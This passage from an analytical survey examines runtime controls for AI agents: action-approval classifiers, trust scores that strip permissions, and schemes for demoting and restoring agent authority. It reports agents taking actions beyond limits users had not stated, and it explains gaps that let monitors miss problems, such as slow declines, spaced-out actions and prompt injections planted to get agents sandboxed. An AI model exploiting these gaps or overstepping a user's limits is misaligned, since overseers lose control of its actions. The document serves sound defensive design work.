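A person has one advantage over the classifier, since they know what they meant. The testers faced commands that anyone paying attention should have stopped, but in the ambiguous tasks that Yang and colleagues used, the agent's actions often looked ordinary and were wrong only because they crossed a limit the user had not stated. Of 143 actions that went too far, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in the results of earlier commands, so even a careful reviewer could not have recovered those rules from that text.

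Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Its engineers concede that switching to auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully approves every action.

Users will find it hard to keep reviewing blocked actions carefully, because most blocks are probably false. If one reviewed action in 1,000 is dangerous, then at Anthropic's error rates the classifier would block about eight dangerous actions and 40 safe ones in every 10,000. A user who approves every blocked action would be right five times out of six, and would learn to keep approving.

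*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users turn on automatic approval more often than beginners, but also interrupt the agent more often. They seem to have switched from judging single commands to supervising the direction of the work, which is closer to reviewing a plan.

During a pause, the system could therefore list the blocked actions together and ask the user what the agent is allowed to touch, instead of requesting a yes or no on one command. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, stating those limits helped the reviewers and changed the agents' behaviour. Across 384 repeated tasks with the limits included, none of the three agents tested proposed an action that exceeded them. However, the researchers took the limits from the answer key, so they were complete and correct, whereas a user answering mid-task would probably leave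 something out.

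## A trust score that removes an AI agent's permissions

Claude Code and Codex count denials and stop the agent at a fixed limit. A system can instead keep a running trust score for each agent and take away permissions as the score falls. *AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) does this for agents that use outside tools, for example to make payments or edit customer records.

The AgentCap software decides, outside the AI model, whether each tool call may go ahead. The agent states what the call is for, and AgentCap checks it against a written policy. The policy can require certain steps to come first, or forbid dangerous combinations such as reading sensitive data and contacting outsiders. It can also reject a detail, such as a payee's account number, that came from an untrusted source. A call that passes gets a short-lived permit for that action only.

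The policy can also set a minimum trust score for an action. In the paper's example, an agent needs a score of at least 0.8 to send money, and AgentCap puts it in a sandbox if its score falls below 0.3. The agent is the primary controller and AgentCap is the arbiter. The fallback is the same agent with fewer permissions, and it may have too few to finish the task.

### Three anomalies to the sandbox

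The trust score *t* lies between 0 and 1, and AgentCap updates it after each outcome:

- After a normal outcome, *t* becomes *t* + *r*(1 − *t*).
- After an anomaly, *t* becomes *t*(1 − *d*).

By default, an agent's score starts at 0.8, *r* is 0.01 and *d* is 0.3. A normal outcome therefore closes 1% of the gap between the score and 1, while an anomaly removes 30% of the score. The last column of the table is an illustration calculated from these rules.

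| Anomalies in a row | Trust | What the agent loses | Normal outcomes needed to get back to 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.560 | Sending money, under the example policy | 79 |
| 2 | 0.392 | Write access | 111 |
| 3 | 0.274 | Everything outside the sandbox | 129 |

Recovering from the first anomaly takes 79 normal outcomes, but a third anomaly without recovery in between adds only 18, because each anomaly removes a share of the remaining trust. If the score recovered fully after each of three anomalies, recovery would take 237 normal outcomes in total, but the score would never fall below 0.56. The score therefore depends on the order of events, as it does in alpha-count.

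### How many false alarms an agent can afford

Suppose a share *p* of an agent's outcomes are anomalies. On average, each outcome adds (1 − *p*)*r*(1 − *t*) to its trust through normal behaviour and takes away *pdt* through anomalies. At a trust of 0.8, the gain and the loss are equal when

0.002(1 − *p*) = 0.24*p*,

which gives a *p* of about 0.8%, or one anomaly in 121 outcomes. A higher rate holds the agent's average trust below the 0.8 it needs to send money. The calculation is the same whether the anomalies are real or not, so a sound agent loses this permission if AgentCap wrongly flags one action in a hundred.

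Solving the same equation for *t* gives the average trust over a long run:

*t* = (1 − *p*)*r* / ((1 − *p*)*r* + *pd*).

| Share of outcomes flagged | Average trust in the long run |
|---|---|
| 0.4% | 0.89 |
| 0.9% | 0.79 |
| 2% | 0.62 |
| 5% | 0.39 |
| 10% | 0.23 |

The first two rates are the false-block rates that Anthropic and OpenAI measured for their own reviewers. AgentCap makes different checks, so its rate could be higher or lower.

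An agent with a good average trust score can also lose permissions temporarily. Even an agent with perfect trust drops to 0.7 after one anomaly and then needs 41 normal outcomes to get back to 0.8. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a sound agent would be unable to send money at least 15% of the time.

### Making the penalty fit the failure

AgentCap's penalty rate is 30 times its reward rate, and both are the same for every action. *IPEK* (2026) uses the same pair of rules for cars that warn each other about road hazards, but varies both rates with the importance of the hazard. A car gains 3% of its missing trust for a correct report on a trivial hazard and loses about 5% of its trust for a false one. For a critical hazard, the figures are 13.5% and 67%.

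The penalty rate is therefore at most about five times the reward rate, which makes the system more forgiving of honest mistakes. If other cars wrongly reject 5% of an honest car's reports on critical hazards, its trust drifts towards 0.79. Under AgentCap, the trust of an agent with the same error rate would drift towards 0.39.

Varying the rates also makes it harder to build up trust on easy work and then misuse it. If a car with a trust score of 0.8 sends one false report about a critical hazard, its score falls to 0.265. It then needs 43 correct reports on trivial hazards to recover, or nine on critical ones. Under AgentCap's fixed rates, 79 harmless lookups would make up for a forbidden payment as well as 79 proper payments would.

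*IPEK* also reduces the penalty when the witness may be wrong. The penalty is 36% smaller if both cars are at the edge of the area from which they can observe the hazard. An agent system could similarly give less weight to denials from a rule that often misfires. The network excludes a car only after its overall score, which combines many witnesses' ratings, has stayed too low for three consecutive 50-second rounds.

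### Denials that cause more denials

AgentCap lowers an agent's trust after every denial, even when low trust was the only reason for the denial. Suppose a false alarm lowers a new agent's trust from 0.8 to 0.56, and the next step in its task is a payment. AgentCap refuses the payment because the score is too low. If the refusal counts as an ordinary anomaly, trust falls to 0.392 and the agent loses write access. If the agent tries the payment again, it ends up in the sandbox.

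Only the first of these three anomalies came from a judgment about the agent's behaviour, and that judgment was wrong. The score itself caused the other two. AgentCap tells the agent why it refused a request, so a capable model might stop asking, but it would be simpler to leave denials for low trust out of the score.

An attacker could exploit the same rule by planting text that gets an agent to attempt three forbidden calls. Even if AgentCap blocked all three, the agent would end up in the sandbox and its user would lose its help. Suresh and Gao leave attackers who adapt to the system for future work.

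### What the test of 23 settings can show

Suresh and Gao tested the trust rules under 23 settings. Each trial included one legitimate request and a series of anomalies.

| Setting varied | Range | Anomalies before the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Share of trust lost per anomaly (*d*) | 0.1 to 0.7 | 10 down to 1 |
| Recovery rate (*r*) | 0.005 to 0.05 | 3 throughout |
| Threshold for partial loss of access | 0.4 to 0.7 | 3 throughout |
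| Threshold for the sandbox | 0.2 to 0.4 | 4 down to 2 |
| Starting trust | 0.6 to 1.0 | 2 up to 4 |

All these counts follow from the update rule. With *d* at 0.1, trust is 0.310 after nine anomalies and 0.279 after ten. The test therefore confirms that the software applies the rule correctly and shows a designer how sensitive the limit is to *d*.

The recovery rate made no difference because the agent's trust score had no chance to recover between anomalies. It would matter a great deal in ordinary use, where the anomaly rate at which an agent's average trust falls below 0.8 ranges from about 0.4% to about 4% across the recovery rates tested.

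AgentCap approved the legitimate request under all 23 settings, but this is weak evidence about false trips. At the default settings, a false trip requires three false alarms close together, which can't happen in a trial with one legitimate request. The result doesn't rule out frequent single errors either. If AgentCap wrongly refused 1% of legitimate requests, it would still approve all of 23 independent requests about 79% of the time, and repeating one request under different settings is weaker evidence than testing independent ones. To measure false trips, researchers would need to run agents on ordinary work for long periods and count how often sound agents lost access.

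### Results against attacks

Suresh and Gao also tested AgentCap on two sets of prompt-injection attacks, AgentDojo and InjecAgent, with one run per condition.

| Benchmark and model | Attacks that succeeded without AgentCap | With AgentCap | Fall in success on tasks without attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% | 5.09% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% | 0% | 7.2 points |
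| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% | 8.63% | 3.9 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% | 0% | 2.0 points |

These figures are for the whole system, so they don't show how much the trust score contributed. The checks on sources, required steps and forbidden combinations can each stop an attack at the first attempt, before the agent has a record of anomalies.

Any score based on denials also misses attacks that the policy allows. Some of the attacks that still succeeded aimed only to change the agent's written answer, and others used details that the policy didn't protect. AgentCap didn't deny these calls, so they didn't lower the agent's trust score.

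The last column suggests false alarms. Suresh and Gao attribute the lost tasks to calls that AgentCap refused because they broke a policy rule, for example by skipping a required earlier step. Each refusal would also have lowered the trust score of an agent that was doing what its user wanted.

### No rule for leaving the sandbox

Suresh and Gao don't say how an agent gets out of the sandbox. If normal outcomes inside it counted toward the agent's score, and the agent left as soon as its score passed 0.3, it would need only four normal outcomes to leave, and the next anomaly would send it straight back. If they didn't count, the score would stay at 0.274 and the agent would stay there until somebody reset it.

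Hysteresis would avoid both problems. If release required a score of 0.8, an agent at 0.274 would need 129 normal outcomes in a row. A sound agent with a false-alarm rate of 0.8% would achieve this on its first attempt about 35% of the time, and a false alarm would only delay its release.

Microsoft's open-source tools for managing agents have inconsistent rules for reinstating them. According to Microsoft's *Trust Score Calibration Guide*, which scores agents from 0 to 1,000, a person must reinstate a quarantined agent, which then starts with a score of 300. After a policy violation, an agent regains 10 points for each day of clean behaviour. At that rate, a reinstated agent would need 30 days to reach 600, the score the guide's strictest settings require for writing data. But Microsoft's *Advanced Trust & Behavior Monitoring* describes a monitor that quarantines an agent after 10 denials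 or 20 consecutive failures and releases it automatically after 15 minutes.

### A linear score for telecom tools

Other designs add and subtract points. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026), for example, does this for agents that share a memory, and blocks an agent from writing or deleting when its score falls below 0.3. A more detailed proposal came from Ericsson in July 2026. Sharma, Uttam and Kumar (2026), in *Toward Standardized Cross-Vendor Agent Tool Trust Management in Autonomous Networks*, score the tools that AI agents use to run a phone network, such as a program that recommends antenna settings. The score is

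100 − (*w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*₅*p*₅),

with a minimum of 0. Each penalty *p* runs from 0 to 100, and the weights *w* add up to 1. The penalties cover:

- recommendations that drift from approved settings
- access to equipment outside the tool's scope
- harm to network performance
- inconsistent recommendations
- recent anomalies, which fade with time.

In the paper's example, a faulty update gives a tool a drift penalty of 60, which is weighted by 0.3 and so lowers the tool's trust score by 18 points. Worse network performance then lowers the score by 10 points and an anomaly lowers it by 3, leaving it at 69. The operator starts watching the tool more closely when the score is below 70. Below 50 the tool can only read data, and below 20 it can do nothing.

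An operator can see where the 31 points went, which is harder with a multiplicative score. If one action causes both drift and worse performance within 60 seconds, the formula counts only the larger penalty. Applied to the example, this rule would leave the score at 79 and the tool fully trusted. In simulations, it reduced unnecessary status changes from 0.31 to 0.19 per event.

However, each penalty has a limit, which is at most 30 points with the default weights. A tool whose recommendations were completely wrong would still score 70 if no other penalty applied, which is too high to trigger even closer monitoring. AgentCap has no such limit, so enough anomalies of any one kind will put an agent in the sandbox.

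The telecom design is also much slower to act. Even if a tool's score falls to zero at once, the tool must spend at least 24 hours under closer monitoring before it loses write access, and another four hours before it loses all access. The delay gives brief problems time to pass, such as a dip in performance during planned maintenance. But a tool that agents call twice a minute, as in the simulations, would handle 2,880 calls in the first 24 hours. Other vendors would learn of the problem almost immediately and could stop using the tool. An operator could also speed up the demotion by changing the policy.

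### Quarantine and the operator's reset

If a tool touches equipment outside its scope, the penalty stays at 100 until an operator acknowledges the violation or a set quarantine period ends. The tool can therefore regain those points without anyone investigating. Regaining authority is harder than regaining points. A read-only tool needs an operator's approval and a score of at least 70 to get its write access back, and then 14 days without an anomaly and a score of at least 80 to be fully trusted again. A tool that has lost all access also needs somebody to fix the cause. Each further loss of all access doubles the observation period before the tool can return, from seven days up to a maximum of 56.

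These rules make false trips disruptive, and the design itself causes some. When one tool loses points, the tools that depend on it lose some too. In simulations at the default setting, this caught 91.7% of the tools that were really affected, but 31.7% of the tools it restricted had not measurably worsened. Sharma and colleagues call such restrictions self-correcting because a tool resumes work after its next clean evaluation, but this conflicts with their requirement for an operator's approval.

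The score also depends on honest reporting, since each vendor assesses its own tools. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that vendors have an incentive to understate problems with their own products and exaggerate their competitors'. They suggest signed records and outside auditors as future remedies.

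## A simulation of fast demotion and slow return

AgentCap removes trust 30 times as fast as it restores it, and other proposals for AI agents favour a similar asymmetry. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) suggests that demotion may need to be faster than promotion. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that share work with AI, lets any team member reduce an agent's autonomy without approval, but requires three to eight work cycles of good results before each promotion. These rules are meant to stop teams from delegating too much too soon.

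Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026) simulated such a rule in *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*. In their Trust-Responsive Authorization Policy (TRAP), the fallback is the same agent with less authority. TRAP demoted agents immediately after a sudden failure, but almost never after a slow decline of the same size.

### Readiness and authority

At each step, TRAP combines three estimates, each between 0 and 1, into a readiness score:

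readiness = 0.5 × trust + 0.3 × stability − 0.2 × risk.

The score determines which of six levels of authority the agent's present condition supports.

| Level | Readiness that supports it | Readiness needed for promotion to it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Below 0.20 | |
| 1 | 0.20 to 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.35 to 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.50 to 0.65 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.65 to 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.80 or more | 0.85 |

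An agent starts at the level its readiness supports. After that, TRAP follows the first of these lines that applies:

1. If readiness has fallen by more than 0.10 since the previous step, lower the agent at once to the level its readiness now supports.
2. Otherwise, if readiness is at least 0.05 above the upper edge of the agent's level, count one good reading. After three in a row, raise the agent one level and start counting again.
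3. Otherwise, leave the level unchanged and set the count back to zero.

A demotion can therefore cross several levels in one step, while each promotion takes at least three steps. Promotion to level 5 is impossible, because even perfect trust and stability with no risk give a readiness of only 0.80. Shihab and colleagues took the weights and limits from their earlier work and did not calibrate them.

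### The simulated traces

The simulator produced 100 traces, each a series of trust, stability and risk values over 100 steps. For the first 40 steps, the agent works normally. Trust starts between 0.60 and 0.75 and stability between 0.65 and 0.85, and both then vary slightly. At step 40, trust drops by between 0.20 and 0.40, stability drops by between 0.10 and 0.25, and risk rises from at most 0.30 to at least 0.60. At step 60, risk falls to between 0.30 and 0.50, and trust and stability start to recover.

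Shihab and colleagues ran TRAP and a symmetric rule on the same traces. The symmetric rule promotes agents exactly as TRAP does, but it also demotes them slowly, by one level after three consecutive readings more than 0.05 below the level's lower edge.

The next table shows an illustrative failure. The fall in readiness, 0.308, equals the average in the traces.

| | Trust | Stability | Risk | Readiness | Level supported |
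|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.215 | 0.535 | 3 |
| After | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.735 | 0.227 | 1 |

### After a sudden failure

If this failure happens in one step, TRAP moves the agent from level 3 to level 1 immediately. The symmetric rule removes level 3 after three readings below 0.45 and level 2 after three more below 0.30, so the agent reaches level 1 at the sixth reading.

In the simulation, TRAP always demoted the agent in the same step as the failure, and the symmetric rule's first demotion came two steps later. Agents had more authority than their readiness supported for an average of 0.8 of the 20 degraded steps under TRAP and 9.8 under the symmetric rule. The symmetric rule's average is higher than the five steps in the illustration partly because its margin can leave an agent one level too high indefinitely. If readiness settles at 0.32, for example, it supports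 only level 1, but the agent stays at level 2 because readiness never falls below 0.30.

TRAP also gave its first promotion sooner, an average of 10.7 steps after recovery began, compared with 17.1 for the symmetric rule. It promoted first in 34 of the 99 traces where the comparison was possible, and at the same time as the symmetric rule in the other 65. Both rules promote in the same way, so their first promotions can come at different times only if they have left the agent at different levels. An earlier first promotion therefore doesn't mean that the agent regained its full authority sooner.

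If readiness falls suddenly from 0.535 to 0.32, TRAP puts the agent at level 1 and promotes it to level 2 after three readings of at least 0.40. Under the symmetric rule, the agent stays at level 2 and needs readings of 0.55 to reach level 3. TRAP's promotion comes first, but it only returns the agent to level 2, where the symmetric rule had kept it.

Full recovery is slow under either rule. If the agent in the main illustration recovered at the traces' average rate, it would reach level 2 after about 17 steps and level 3 after about 38, just before the trace ended.

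### The cost of one false reading

The simulation hardly tests false trips, because every agent in it actually gets worse at step 40. Under TRAP's rules, though, a one-step error can be enough to demote an agent. Suppose an error raises the risk estimate for the agent with readiness 0.535 from 0.215 to 0.735 for a single step, while trust and stability stay the same. Readiness falls by 0.104, to 0.431, and TRAP demotes the agent to level 2.

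At the next step the estimate is correct again and readiness returns to 0.535, but promotion to level 3 requires 0.55. The agent therefore stays at level 2 until its readiness is higher than it was before the error. The symmetric rule would have ignored the false reading, as the A330's computers usually did with brief spikes. A designer who expected such errors in an agent's risk estimate would need to filter them out before TRAP acted on them.

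### When the decline is gradual

In another experiment, Shihab and colleagues kept the size of each decline the same but spread it over 5, 10 or 20 steps. The table shows how many of the 20 degraded steps, on average, agents spent with too much authority. The last column is for a rule that never changes the agent's starting level.

| Length of decline | TRAP | Symmetric rule | Fixed level |
|---|---|---|---|
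| 1 step | 0.8 | 9.8 | 19.9 |
| 5 steps | 18.9 | 10.1 | 19.1 |
| 10 steps | 18.2 | 10.3 | 17.9 |
| 20 steps | 15.9 | 9.9 | 15.4 |

TRAP demoted the agent in only four of the 300 gradual declines. Those four each lasted five steps and included a single drop of more than 0.10. At the two longer decline lengths, TRAP did slightly worse than the fixed level because it had promoted five of the agents before the decline began.

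In the illustration, readiness falls from 0.535 to 0.227 over twenty steps, or about 0.015 per step. It stops supporting level 3 at the third step and level 2 at the thirteenth. The symmetric rule demotes the agent at the eighth and eighteenth steps, so the agent has too much authority for ten steps in total. TRAP never demotes the agent, so it has too much authority for eighteen steps.

TRAP's averages are lower for longer declines only because readiness takes longer to fall below the agent's level and the count stops after 20 steps. If readiness stayed at 0.227 after that, the agent would keep level 3 indefinitely.

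Whether a decline counts as sudden also depends on how often the arbiter takes a reading. If the whole fall takes two seconds, an arbiter that takes a reading every two seconds measures one drop of 0.308 and demotes the agent, while one that takes ten readings a second measures twenty small drops and doesn't demote it. More frequent checks let SOTER's arbiter wait longer and still switch safely, but they can stop TRAP from demoting at all. Comparing each reading with the one from two seconds earlier, instead of with the previous reading, would avoid this problem, though slower declines would still not trigger a demotion.

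### Changing the settings

Shihab and colleagues also varied TRAP's settings one at a time, using the sudden failures.

| Setting | Values tested | Average steps to first promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Margin above the level's upper edge | 0.03, 0.05, 0.07 | 9.2, 10.7, 12.6 |
| Good readings needed in a row | 2, 3, 4 | 9.5, 10.7, 11.7 |
| Drop that causes a demotion | 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 | 10.7 for all three |
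| Weights in the readiness score | Four combinations | 10.0 to 12.6, with no steady trend |

As expected, requiring stronger evidence delayed promotion. Changing the size of drop that triggers a demotion made no difference because every sudden failure produced a drop larger than 0.15. This threshold would matter for gradual declines, but the researchers didn't vary it in those cases.

A very low limit would catch most slow declines, because almost any dip would move the agent to the level its readiness supported. But the simulator's settings imply that readiness typically changes by about 0.015 per step in normal operation, as much as it does per step in the twenty-step decline. An agent close to the edge of its level would therefore soon lose that level by chance and need three readings well above the edge to regain it.

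### Promotions before trust has recovered

On average, 55.5% of TRAP's promotions during recovery came while trust was still below 0.60, compared with 48.0% for the symmetric rule. The researchers chose 0.60 for this comparison, and it isn't an established safety limit.

These promotions are possible because the readiness score lets one estimate make up for another. When recovery begins, risk drops at once, which raises readiness before trust has recovered. In the illustration, trust is only about 0.58 at the first promotion and reaches 0.79 by the second. A designer could set a minimum trust for each promotion, much as AgentCap does for payments, but Shihab and colleagues did not test this.

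### Agents in the same condition at different levels

TRAP's decisions depend on how an agent reached its current condition. Suppose two agents that started at level 3 both have a readiness of 0.32. One agent's readiness fell suddenly, so TRAP demoted it to level 1. The other's declined slowly, and that agent is still at level 3. If readiness stays at 0.32, neither agent's level will change.

Shihab and colleagues found that, in ordinary simulated runs, agents were at two or more different levels in 46% to 69% of cases where the same combination of trust, stability and risk recurred. The figure depended on how broadly they defined "the same". They also constructed histories that ended in identical conditions. At a readiness of 0.536, one agent finished at level 0 and another at level 3.

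If readiness held steady, the gap between the two agents would narrow to one level. Under TRAP's rules, the agent at level 0 would reach level 1 after three readings and level 2 after six. It would stop there because level 3 requires a readiness of 0.55.

Some dependence on history is useful because a bad record can reveal a hidden fault. But TRAP's levels are a poor record of failures, since they depend so much on how quickly readiness fell. Someone seeing an agent at level 3 couldn't tell whether it was fit for that level or had declined too slowly to be demoted.

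### Adding a trigger for low readiness

Shihab and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, adding a second trigger that demotes an agent when its readiness is too low, however slowly it fell. Some heat detectors in buildings similarly respond to either a rapid rise in temperature or a fixed maximum, so they also catch slow fires. *HAIF* has a similar pair of rules, under which a team reduces an agent's autonomy after either one critical error or two consecutive cycles with too many errors.

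The benefit would depend on how strict the new trigger was. The next table applies three versions to the twenty-step decline in the illustration.

| Readings that cause a demotion | Steps at which the agent is demoted | Steps with too much authority |
|---|---|---|
| Three in a row, more than 0.05 below the level's lower edge | 8 and 18 | 10 |
| Three in a row below the edge | 5 and 15 | 4 |
| One below the edge | 3 and 13 | 0 |

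The first version uses the same test as the symmetric rule, so TRAP would still respond immediately to sudden failures and would match that rule on slow ones. It would also reduce the effect of history, because a steady readiness could support at most two neighbouring levels. The stricter versions act sooner, but chance dips would cause more demotions, and each would be slow to reverse. The second version, which ignores dips shorter than three readings, looks like a reasonable place to start testing.

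A trigger based on low scores can fail in another way if the score fades with time. Modgil (2026), in *Bistable by Construction*, replayed 20 coding-agent runs through a monitor whose alarm score rose after signs of trouble and halved every 150 seconds. In every run, the score passed the alarm limit and stayed above it when actions came a second or less apart, but never reached the limit when they came 150 seconds or more apart. A monitor that counted actions instead of seconds raised the same alarms at every speed. TRAP counts readings, but its readiness score could have the same problem if it used a trust estimate that recovered with time.

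### What a real agent would add

Shihab and colleagues have not run TRAP with a real agent, and its levels carry no actual permissions. The simulation therefore can't show whether a demotion would prevent harm or how much work it would interrupt. They also measured excess authority against the readiness score itself. If that score were wrong, an agent could have too much authority without the measure showing it.

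Experiments with language models suggest this could happen. Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, had three models answer questions about budgets, stock levels and similar records that changed over 100 turns. Their accuracy fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after the twentieth. Even if TRAP's trust estimate had matched accuracy exactly, readiness would have fallen by only about 0.0125 per turn on average, too slowly for a demotion.

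Stability was also a poor warning sign. Şenol measures it by the similarity between repeated answers to the same question, which rose from 0.94 to 0.98 for GPT-4o-mini as accuracy collapsed. If TRAP measured stability this way, the increase would raise the agent's readiness. A trigger for low readiness would then help only if the trust or risk estimate captured the errors.

These were older and smaller models, and stronger ones may cope better. The experiment also suggests an alternative to demotion, since accuracy was 52 to 59 percentage points higher when Şenol replaced the conversation history with a correct summary of the current records. Slow decline may also affect groups of agents. In simulations, *Agent Drift* (2026) found that it became detectable after a median of 73 interactions.

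### Demoting one skill at a time

*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) proposes demoting an agent according to how often people have to correct its work. The agent has a separate level of autonomy for each skill. The agent begins by observing, then writes drafts that a person reviews in full, then produces work that needs approval before it takes effect, and finally works alone under monitoring.

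The correction rate is the share of outputs in a batch that a person had to correct. If it exceeds a limit, or if the agent's uncertainty about unfamiliar work is too high, the system demotes that skill automatically. To regain the level, the skill has to meet four conditions:

- The correction rate is below a stricter limit.
- It is lower than it was three batches earlier.
- If there is an automatic quality score, enough outputs pass it.
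- A person authorises the promotion again.

This trigger detects gradual decline. Suppose the limit is 20% and the correction rate in successive batches is 4%, 8%, 12%, 16% and 22%. The system demotes the skill after the fifth batch, although the rate never rose by more than six percentage points from one batch to the next.

The conditions for return are weaker than they look. If the next batch has a correction rate of 3%, the skill may already meet the first two conditions, because the rate three batches earlier was 12%. A skill that has never needed a correction can't meet the second condition, because a rate of zero can't fall. The decision to return therefore depends heavily on the person who authorises the promotion. A designer might also require several good batches in a row.

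Malik (2026), in *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale*, describes a similar arrangement that a major cloud provider uses for AI agents that repair its network. If an agent fails too often on one category of incident within a set period, the system lowers its authority for that category only. A false trip therefore does less harm than if the agent lost authority over everything. But when one fault affects all of an agent's skills, the system demotes each skill only after that skill has failed separately. The system therefore has a second trigger, which can restrict all the agents to giving advice if the overall failure rate jumps. Malik doesn't report the limits or how often either trigger has fired.

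Weber and Taneja have not tested their demotion rule either. Their pilot tested whether the system could restore the quality of an agent's answers when the topic changed. A judge model scored the answers 0.957 on average before the change and 0.930 after it. The average returned to 0.957 when the system switched to another way of generating answers.

A low correction rate can also be a sign of approval fatigue. If a reviewer caught errors as rarely as the testers in Anthropic's study caught dangerous commands, even an agent that was always wrong would have a correction rate of about 14%, below the 20% limit in the illustration. Weber and Taneja recommend monitoring reviewers too, by occasionally planting known errors and checking whether reviewers catch them.
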